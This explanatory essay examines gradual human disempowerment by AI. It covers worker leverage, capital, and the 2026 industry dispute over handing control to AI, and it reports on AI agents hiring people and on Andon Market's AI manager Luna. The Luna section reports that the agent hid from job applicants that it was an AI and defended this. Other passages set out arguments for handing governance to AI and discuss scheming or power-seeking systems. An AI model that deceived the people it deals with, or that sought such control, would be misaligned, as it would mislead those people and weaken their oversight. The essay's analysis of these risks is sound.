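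Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of a person's money and daily life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years while performing around the world. Krook also imagines a self-driving car, designed to prevent injuries, that will not take its owner to a friend's birthday party because it is raining. The trip may be dangerous, but the owner can no longer decide for herself whether to go.

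Krook states four assumptions. The first is that people have free will, and that no reward can make up for losing their autonomy. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will leave more and more decisions to it. The fourth is that institutions will then start to resist human decisions, because AI's decisions are faster and better.

The argument depends most on the last assumption. A woman who always follows her navigation app has not lost her freedom, because she can turn it off and take another road, whereas Spears couldn't dismiss her guardian. Advice becomes something like guardianship when refusing it is forbidden or ruinously expensive, for example because no insurer will cover a person who drives herself. Krook offers little argument of his own that this would happen and relies on Kulveit and colleagues instead. His first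 assumption is also stronger than he needs. Someone could think that good health is worth some loss of autonomy and still object to giving up nearly all of it.

The loss of skill is the part of the argument that can be tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, but this falls well short of showing that people would become unable to run their own lives. Skill matters to the wider argument mostly because it affects what people can refuse. When the bicycle-shop owner could still read a balance sheet, she could have dropped her agent if its price doubled or it started ignoring her instructions. Now she would have to find an accountant first, and there may be none left if agents have done the accounts everywhere for twenty years.

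### When a worker has leverage

Most of these arguments are about a future in which people have no work. People who supervise AI agents or act as their bodies do have work, so what matters in their case is what happens if they stop. The effect can be very different if one worker stops than if all of them stop together.

The company with 300 bicycle shops employs 900 mechanics, directed by an AI system, at €150 a day each. Each mechanic brings in €400 a day after the cost of parts. Rent, computing and loan payments come to €180,000 a day, which leaves a daily profit of €45,000. If one mechanic walks out, the company loses €250 a day until it replaces her. With an AI system to instruct the new person, that might take four days, so her departure would cost the company only €1,000 and she has little bargaining power.

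If all 900 mechanics walk out, the company loses €180,000 a day instead of making €45,000. A ten-day strike therefore costs it €2.25 million, as much as paying every mechanic an extra €20 a day for 125 days. A mechanic who had almost no leverage alone has a good deal of it as part of the group, provided the company cannot find 900 replacements. AI direction can weaken a strike even without robots. If displaced office workers could take over after five days, with an AI system talking them through each repair, the strike would cost the company half as much and the mechanics might lose their jobs.

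Now suppose the company can hire robots at a day's notice, each doing one mechanic's work:

| | No substitute | Robots at €180 a day | Robots at €100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's daily result with the mechanics at work | +€45,000 | +€45,000 | +€45,000 |
| Company's daily result during a strike | −€180,000 | +€18,000 | +€90,000 |
| What the strike costs the company per day | €225,000 | €27,000 | Nothing; it gains €45,000 |
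| Highest daily wage the company could be made to pay for long | €200 | €180 | €100 |

In the middle column, a robot costs more than a mechanic, so the company has no reason to use one. All 900 mechanics still have their jobs at the same pay, but their strike has lost nearly nine-tenths of its force. Employment and wage figures would not change, so they are a poor guide to whether people are losing influence.

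A whole workforce would keep its leverage for longer than the staff of one company. Nine hundred spare robots can break a strike at the bicycle shops, but breaking a strike by every driver, builder and nurse in the country would take a huge number. If the number of robots doubled every year, however, they would go from covering a tenth of all manual work to all of it in little more than three years. Workers might feel secure for most of the time they had leverage and then lose it within a single term of parliament.

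A supervisor's refusal to work works differently, because the agents can carry on without her. If the company that sells bicycle safety certificates could sell them unchecked, it would make more money during a strike by its checkers. The checkers have leverage only if work stops until they approve it, and a company will rarely arrange that against its own interest. A law can force it to, by forbidding the sale of certificates without a qualified person's signature, and so can an insurer, by refusing to cover unsigned ones.

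Supervisors' leverage also depends on who may sign. If any adult can, the company will replace a troublesome checker the same day. If only licensed mechanics can, and there are few of them, they have about as much power as a doctors' association. But a legislature that creates this power can take it away, and companies would have good reason to ask for that. Supervisors' leverage over employers therefore depends on their influence over the state, which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. A few exceptional experts might be hard to replace even without a law, but their bargaining power would do little to help everyone else.

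Leverage over a government differs from leverage over an employer. Duvenaud's example is the convoy of Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the COVID-19 pandemic to protest against a vaccine requirement and honked for weeks. In future, he says, "no one will have big trucks". The truckers' power came from blocking streets as well as from the goods they normally carried, so automation would take away their means of protest as well as their jobs. Soldiers and officials matter even more. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade thousands of people to follow orders, whereas a general with an automated army might need only the access codes.

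### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start by measuring how much influence people have. Useful figures would include AI's share of national income, the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Deger Turan, a coauthor who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is helping to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Influence is hard to distinguish from mere presence. A simple index would count a clerk who approves forty purchases a day as human oversight, even if she never refuses one. A better measure would record how often a person's refusal changes what happens.

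Other proposals would limit what people may delegate to AI. Governments could require human decisions in critical areas, or restrict AI systems from owning assets. Such rules would give people the kind of leverage that licensed checkers have. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise these rules but fail to deliver them because of competition with other countries. The rules would also have to require real judgement, since a company could meet a simple signature requirement by having an employee sign without reviewing the decision.

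Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing the income that AI generates, to redistribute money and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. One option would be a token tax. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers already bill many customers by the token, so a government could add a charge to each one. Such a tax would probably save few jobs. If a person is paid €25 for bookkeeping that an agent does for €1, even a 100% tax would raise the agent's cost only to €2. The tax could still raise a lot of money, although firms might move their computing to countries without it.

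A government that relies on token taxes gets its income from machines, which is the situation Drago and Laine warn about. It could afford to pay every citizen a generous income, but it would lose no revenue if it stopped. A token tax may therefore prevent poverty without improving citizens' leverage, unless they have a claim to the money that a later government cannot easily cancel.

Drago and Laine put more faith in choosing which technologies to build. They favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, systems that individual users control, and defences against AI-enabled attacks, so that fear of such attacks doesn't become a reason to concentrate power. This would keep people economically useful for longer, and would help the bicycle mechanic if it let her run her own shop. But if replacing her were cheaper, somebody would have to keep paying for the more expensive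 technology, and competition would discourage that, as it does the other remedies.

Better forecasts might make it easier to agree on actions that require sacrifice. Duvenaud and others are training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930, to see how well they predict what came next. If the method works on the past, researchers could use it to estimate what would happen under different policies today. The work is at an early stage, and keeping later knowledge out of the old text has been difficult.

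*Gradual Disempowerment* says in its summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Duvenaud suspects that any lasting solution would need strong coordination between countries. That also frightens him, because a world government with bad values might be impossible to remove. He expects AI to make coordination easier over time, while people's influence shrinks. He hopes countries will agree while people still have enough influence to shape the terms.

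## The view that ownership, law and aligned AI would keep people in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues that people who own capital or hold office could keep their power after AI had made their labour worthless. A retired mechanic who lives on dividends does no work, for example, but shops still stock what she likes and politicians still want her vote. Davidson, who also co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, spent only a couple of days on the notes and calls them "very rough". They are still a useful statement of the case, partly because some of the researchers whose paper he criticises replied at length in the comments.

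### Income without wages

If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income comes from capital, as profits, rent and interest. People receive all of that income as long as they own the capital.

An invented town of 100 households earns €10 million a year. Wages supply €6 million, or €60,000 per household, and capital supplies €4 million. Ten large owners get €340,000 each from capital, sixty small savers get €10,000 each, and the other thirty households own no capital. AI then takes over all the work. Wages fall to zero, the town's income triples, and every household keeps its share of the capital.

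| Household | Number | Income before | Income after | After, with a 20% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large owner | 10 | €400,000 | €2,550,000 | €2,100,000 |
| Small saver | 60 | €70,000 | €75,000 | €120,000 |
| No capital | 30 | €60,000 | €0 | €60,000 |
| **Whole town** | 100 | €10 million | €30 million | €30 million |

People receive every euro in all three cases. Davidson objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why people would stop earning money from work but says little about why machines would come to own property. He doesn't think competition would cause this either, because an owner can compete by telling her AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

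But the ten large owners' share of the town's income rises from 40% to 85%, and thirty households lose all their income unless the town taxes the others. A mechanic with no savings could buy shares while AI still depends on her manual work. Income from capital rises 7.5-fold in this example, so to replace her wage later, she would need shares that pay €8,000 a year before the rise. At a 5% return, those shares would cost €160,000. She would need more if the large owners reinvested their income while she spent hers, because her share of the capital would shrink.

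AI systems might also earn wages, if the law allowed it. Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of the compute the systems run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, he thinks governments could easily tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. If AI systems earned €12 million of the town's €30 million, a 50% tax would raise people's share from €18 million to €24 million.

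One critic replied that some AI systems would earn more than they cost to run, as successful companies do, and reinvest the difference. They might also avoid tax by blurring the line between consumption and investment. A new data centre, for example, could be a business expense or something the AI system wants for its own sake. Davidson conceded that this was a distinctive way the economy could shift towards what AI systems prefer.

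Small differences in returns would eventually have a large effect on who owns capital. If AI systems started with 1% of all capital and earned 10% a year while people earned 5%, the AI systems would own half after about 99 years. Davidson answers that people could have equally good AI investing for them, so their returns needn't be lower.

### What ownership depends on

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that property rights seem secure to Americans and Britons only because a state enforces them, and that people who live entirely on dividends or redistributed taxes depend on that state more heavily. Davidson asked why, since all income already depends on the law. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, because wages are a second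 source of security, and people without them would have more to fear from a single bad government.

As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In the invented town, a fund that owned a fifth of the capital and paid all households equally would give each €60,000 a year, the same as the tax. This income would also be harder to cancel than a benefit, because the government would have to confiscate property instead of just leaving a payment out of the next budget. Large owners might resist a precedent that threatened their own property. The households would still need courts and police willing to protect them.

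They would also need access to good investments. The person answering for Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This partly changed when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). But private investors had already received its earlier gains. Davidson thinks such restrictions would favour the few people allowed to invest, at the expense of other people and AI systems.

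Even secure owners might have little say over what happens in their name. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings helped set customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king does neither. The bicycle-shop owner who can no longer read a balance sheet could end up in a similar position. She would still get her 8% every year, but she wouldn't notice if her agent started selling bicycles with cracked frames.

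Davidson would reply that investors already trust venture capitalists with decisions they don't follow, and that only a badly misaligned agent would betray its owner. This may protect the owner's income, but if she can't check the agent's work, she can't tell whether the agent is that trustworthy.

### Consumers and culture

AI systems may soon produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture anyway, because they would have the money and producers would compete for it. Some would get hooked on addictive content, as many already do on TikTok. But he argues that these people would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

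Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. He doubts that wealth offers much protection, citing a group of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan by people who live on what their posts earn. He says these people influence even Elon Musk, who is over ten million times richer. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that make culture. But people also own today's clickbait businesses, and those businesses still produce clickbait because it pays.

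A reader of the exchange made a more hopeful argument. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, although he was hostile to it, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. If AI made witty content easy to produce, groups that wanted people to stay in charge could fund 1% of all content and still make it as entertaining as the rest. People might then choose it because they liked its message. But they would have to come across it, which depends on who runs the recommendation systems.

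### Whether leaders would let their own power go

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose control. He counts only dozens of them. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders could have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and AI could help them reach agreements. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each has to consider how rivals will respond.

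Suppose two AI companies each make €10 billion a year while their boards keep a veto over what their AI systems do. If one drops its veto, it makes €15 billion that year and its rival makes €4 billion. The rival then drops its veto too, and both make €8 billion a year from then on. The first company gains €5 billion in the first year and loses €2 billion in every later year, so dropping the veto is a mistake for a company that expects to be in business for four years or more.

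But if one bad year is enough to ruin a rival that keeps control, the company that moves first takes the whole market and avoids the later losses. Leaders are therefore less able to cooperate when a short lead is decisive, which is more likely if AI speeds up AI research.

Events in 2026 give each side some support. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for regulation of the most advanced AI in very similar written proposals. This fits Davidson's picture of a small group that can see the danger. By September, though, AI executives and researchers increasingly described a race they couldn't safely slow on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Recognizing the danger had not been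 enough to solve the problem, although government regulation is one of the solutions Davidson has in mind.

Kulveit also doubts that people who formally hold power would keep real control. British officials, for example, do many things in the king's name that the king did not decide. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with people at the top merely approving the results. He says that if the systems served a president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist.

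Another reader thought the history of kings supported the opposite conclusion. England executed Charles I and deposed James II, France executed Louis XVI, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. If AI took power like that, it would resemble the violent takeover in familiar AI catastrophe stories more than a slow, peaceful loss of control.

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. One of Davidson's critics imagines a ruler who is content to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Other leaders might want to cooperate but fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson adds that one country's AI might be unable to verify that another country's AI will keep a promise, because it would have to inspect code and training data that the other country would want to keep secret.

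### Everyone's loss or most people's

Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a small number of people. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers had solved alignment, but guesses, without a calculation, that such scenarios are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He found the strongest version of the opposing story he could write more convincing than he had expected.

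Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves. In that case, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He also doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for long, because companies could put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a person. Another critic replied that a solution might make AI perform worse, so competing companies wouldn't use it. Davidson would count those companies' systems as misaligned. The two sides may therefore expect some of the same disasters but classify them differently.

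Davidson also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, since people could see a gradual loss of influence happening and respond with AI's help. This is less reassuring for people who depend on wages. They would have the strongest reason to respond, but if robots multiplied quickly, they could lose most of their leverage within a few years and be the least able to do so.

Davidson's conclusion offers little reassurance to a mechanic with no capital, who would have no more say if ten families controlled the town than if AI systems did. Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour had lost its value, and he regards this as a real way that power could become concentrated.

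She might still live well. If the town's income grew a hundredfold instead of threefold, a 0.6% tax would be enough to give every household €60,000 a year. But she would depend on other people being willing to keep paying, and she couldn't go on strike if they stopped. Her best chance to secure shares or legal rights would come earlier, while AI systems still needed her as a body or a supervisor.

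### Handing over decisions on purpose

Davidson also objects to treating every decision people give to AI as a loss. He thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better and even increase people's effective control over events. He therefore argues that refusing to hand over decisions could be "a grave mistake".

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger writes that developers could make AI more virtuous than people, and that it would reason better and keep up with events that move too fast for people. The blogger would first want strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. The systems should also be good at moral reasoning, willing to revise their values for good reasons, and otherwise stable in what they want. They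 should prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, before running anything larger. Bentham's Bulldog says current systems' preferences aren't consistent enough.

The essay compares this to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove them at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog expects that a full handover would give AI control of the legal system, perhaps after digital minds win political rights and outnumber people. For example, in a town with 200 human voters, a company might add 10,000 digital voters overnight.

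Bentham's Bulldog replies that good decisions may matter more than who makes them, and suggests that people could keep control of nearby resources while AI directs distant parts of space. People would then depend on far more powerful AI systems to respect that boundary.

People who hand over control might also be unable to take it back. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong forum post, warns that keeping human institutions in place may not be enough, because they could atrophy. For example, parliament might still meet after its members had forgotten how to write a law. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to a handoff even if the AI is benevolent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

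Another defence of disempowerment doesn't require AI to share human goals. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter compared people to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, who lost relative power but did not necessarily live worse, while most other people gained. The commenter argued that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, their flourishing could be good in itself. The commenter also argued that people could live peacefully on their property, much as retirees do, and that the law would protect them as it now protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of society combined.

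Others asked whether dolphins could have used law to keep humans out of their habitat. The comparison is crude, but it is fair to ask who would enforce the rules. Laws protect weak people today partly because most other people need the same protection, and much more powerful AI systems might not need it. Aristocrats also had estates, while a mechanic without property would have nothing to trade once her labour was worthless.

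### The public dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies argued openly about these questions in November 2026. In a lecture that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

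A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. It also quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

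Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead scientific research and that "they'll be ordering humans" around, which would give scientists something like the body role. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

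Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Earlier that month, Altman had also used the phrase "terrible idea" about a gradual handover, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

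Amodei accepts that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses, and may need to restrict how independently AI builds its successors. He also distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That distinction is sensible for any single task, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' worry that many sensible handovers could add up to government by AI.

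On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on those limits and have safeguards in place before each increase. The proposal is fairly specific, but it depends on agreement between competitors.

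Some observers doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from his writing that he supported a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But he objected that no AI company had a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative he knew of was at least as bad, except not building it. He quoted the OpenAI employee known online as roon, who found handover easy to oppose in principle but thought the organisations that gave more of themselves to bringing it about did best.

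## How much AI systems need human bodies, and for how long

Every view described so far assumes something about how much AI systems will need people to do physical work. Until recently there was little evidence to test those assumptions. In 2026 AI agents began openly hiring and directing people, on a small scale and partly for publicity. Meanwhile, robots and driverless taxis were taking over some physical work.

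### RentAHuman

RentAHuman is an online marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. A requester describes a task, its location and the proof required. People apply, and the requester picks one of them or lets an AI agent choose. The payment stays in escrow until the requester has checked the proof and approved the work. An agent can do all of this through software, without opening the website. The company claims on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, to have more than 787,000 profiles across over 100 countries.

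The agent in the bicycle shop could use such a site to inspect a bicycle in another city. It might offer €15 for six photographs of the frame, including a close-up of the serial number to prove that the person had found the right bicycle. The real jobs are often odder. In October, someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." But *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that an artist had posted the job to try out the site. Another job paid €9, with no reason given, for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it.

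*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), the most detailed count, examined 779 tasks listed publicly on 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Only 48.5% required any action in the physical world. The rest included marketing, creative work and software testing. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic for now because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do.

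### How many of the requesters are agents

Of the 779 listings, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Users or the platform assign these labels, and YeckehZaare warns that outsiders cannot check them using the public data. The 72 listings labelled as agent or bot came from only 20 displayed names. One name accounts for half of these listings and also appears on 13 labelled as human.

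RentAHuman may have labelled some agents' listings as human, as well as the reverse. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the platform two weeks after it opened. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software, and the platform had labelled all 99 "human". If agents posted everything that came through those channels, they posted about a third of the listings in February. But a person can also use those channels, or tell an agent exactly what to post, and Liteplo says that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". The share of tasks that an agent thought of by itself could therefore be well below the tenth that the May labels suggest.

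In February the platform reported 539,000 registered workers, while the 303 listings offered 12,049 places, or one for every 45 workers. Requesters had filled at most 2.4% of those places, or 0.8% by another count in the same paper. The median offer was $25. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed nobody hired. One of the researchers applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot, but never heard that the application had succeeded and was never paid. By the end of May, requesters had cancelled more than half of the listings that YeckehZaare studied. Two rival marketplaces had four open listings between them in August.

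RentAHuman is good evidence that people will take orders from software for small sums, but only weak evidence that agents have much use for them. An agent can spend only what somebody has given it, and few owners have yet given their agents both a budget and a goal that requires physical work. A specialised marketplace might also miss some of the demand, because an agent that needs a parcel moved can book an ordinary courier, who may never learn that software placed the order.

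Physical action appeared in 75% of the listings labelled as coming from agents and 45% of those labelled human, which suggests that agents would ask for it more often than humans do. YeckehZaare treats this pattern as a hypothesis because research fieldwork makes up a large part of the agent listings and the comparison is based on so few names.

About 31% of all the listings asked for proof of identity, and 24% required the worker to use an outside account or prove that they had one. The study can't separate requirements that were the task itself from those that only proved its completion. Still, some requesters seem to want a recognised person more than physical labour. Better robots would not remove that demand. It would last as long as banks, websites and governments require a human, and could end suddenly if they changed their rules.

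### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, found its workers on Indeed, an ordinary job site. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, signed a three-year lease and opened the shop in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and telephone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's first two weeks, also mentions deals with local artists and a book club.

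In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna named three people at Andon Labs and said it asked humans to approve large purchases and changes to policy or opening hours. Luna was a kind of middle manager, because some people supervised it and others served as its body. The workers opened and looked after the shop, while customers ordered by talking to Luna on a wired telephone.

In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy two mugs from a shop while its AI manager, Luna, was offline. An employee was there but wasn't authorised to accept cash, cards or electronic payments. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other. The mugs arrived broken. Any shop assistant could have sold two mugs in a minute, so the delay came from how Andon Labs and Luna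 had divided authority.

Luna also made more ordinary errors. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale. It chose a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Luna's hiring raises a more serious problem, because it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It interviewed them by telephone and offered some of them a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It explained that disclosing this in the job advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This may well be true, but applicants who might be deterred would want to know before they accept, while they can still turn the job down or ask for higher pay.

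The shop has made sales but no profit. Andon Labs had started a year earlier with a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson says agents do best in simple operations. He joked at a conference for executives that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software can't send commands to a coffee machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent also does the hiring, therefore employs baristas.

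### The first dismissal

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. It said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Under Luna's staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could lead to dismissal.

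Luna took months to act because, in Andon Labs' words, the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company then told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the rules and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company concedes in its announcement that it had to remind Luna to act.

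This was at most a shared decision, because a manager who asks a deputy whether a particular worker is really the right fit is already suggesting an answer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also suspects that the people behind the project led Luna to its decision, and calls the shop something of a stunt. Andon Labs replayed the case with other models. The most advanced reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated. These replays are more informative than the single event, but they began from a record that Luna and its owners had already produced.

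Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the shop's staff. It guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection so that, as it wrote when the shop opened, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". It added, "For now." The dismissed worker had a human employer who could have overruled the agent and would have had to answer for an unlawful decision. Another company might use an agent the same way but spend much less time reviewing its recommendations.

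The workers' accounts conflict. One who had been there since the opening told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop was losing money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". The contented worker seems to have had more freedom than most shop assistants, but he had it because his manager kept losing track of things, which better models may not do. Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". By December, according to a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than those in the August reports, so its errors in the summer may be a poor guide to how it manages people now.

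### Software that already gives orders

Whether Luna was the first depends on what counts as a boss. In 2019 *The Verge*, a technology news site, published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a warehouse system that tracked how fast each person worked. The system automatically generated warnings and dismissals, though human supervisors could override them. On delivery platforms, software has long offered couriers their next job, calculated their pay and suspended the accounts of those whose performance fell short. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software doing some or all of a manager's job.

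Software that manages workers is already common. For a survey published in 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, questioned managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. At least one such tool was used by 90% of the American firms, 79% of those in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% of the Japanese ones. These figures include simple scheduling and monitoring software, so they don't show that machines run most workplaces. Many of the managers said the tools improved their decisions. But more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a bad decision, and about as many had trouble following the tools' logic, which makes it hard for workers to contest those decisions.

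The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person in this position a "reverse centaur". In chess, a centaur is a human player helped by a computer, with the human as the head and the machine as the body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head. Doctorow's standard example is an Amazon delivery driver whose van has cameras that track where she looks. Software sets her pace, and she is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. The term covers much the same people as the body role, but it also implies that the machine wears the person out for somebody else's benefit. So the contented employee at Andon Market was in the body role but wasn't much of a reverse centaur. Many warehouse workers, however, have been reverse centaurs for years under software far simpler than Luna.

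How much say workers keep therefore depends more on what the software's owner measures and how easily workers can refuse than on how intelligent the software is. Studies that YeckehZaare reviews found that workers under more algorithmic monitoring trusted the platform less and worried more about privacy, and that some avoided tasks that required tracking. Workers can avoid such tasks on a marketplace with many requesters, but this is much harder for someone with one employer and rent to pay.

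Agents could also make monitoring heavier because they can't check work in person, though the burden seems to come from hiring strangers at a distance, whether the requester is an agent or a human. An agent that hires someone to photograph a bicycle, for example, has to rely on the evidence the worker sends back. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how much it required workers to reveal, record or do so that the requester could confirm the work. Overall, 56% of listings scored 4 or 5, and one in five required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. Listings with agent labels scored 4 or 5 about as often as those with human labels (58% and 56%). The scale is the study's own and has not been tested with workers.

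### Filming the work

RentAHuman's home page also offers to "collect human data on autopilot". This is the data role, and some of the data helps train machines to take over the body role. Robots learn many movements by imitation, and footage of people working with their hands is still scarce, so companies pay people to produce it.

In 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* described a man in southern India who spent his working day folding hand towels with a camera strapped to his forehead. His employer sold the recordings to companies training AI systems. He had to take each towel from a basket with his right hand, shake it out with both hands, fold it three times and place it in the left corner of the desk. If he missed a step or took more than a minute, he had to start again.

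His job resembles the body role, since he is even told which hand to use, but it helps produce a robot that can fold towels. This is a physical version of the Codifier's Curse, in which experts record the judgements that are later used to replace them. He has less bargaining power than an expert because nearly everyone can fold a towel, so the buyer can film somebody else.

A hypothetical example shows why companies would pay for this even if it takes a huge amount of footage. Suppose a laundry company buys 50,000 hours of footage at €20 an hour, or €1 million. If the footage lets it run 1,000 robots that each save €10,000 a year after all other costs, the savings cover the €1 million in a little over five weeks. The company could use the same footage for the next 1,000 robots, but the people who recorded it would have been paid only once.

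Paid filming might still last for some time, because each new task, tool and kitchen layout could require more footage. A boom in this work adds jobs in which people follow exact instructions from machines or their makers, but it is also a sign that investors expect to need fewer of those people later.

### What robotaxis still need people for

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a machine taking over a physical job that millions of people do. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week without a driver. The cars can clearly do the job, but not all of these rides took work from a human driver, since some passengers would otherwise have walked or stayed at home.

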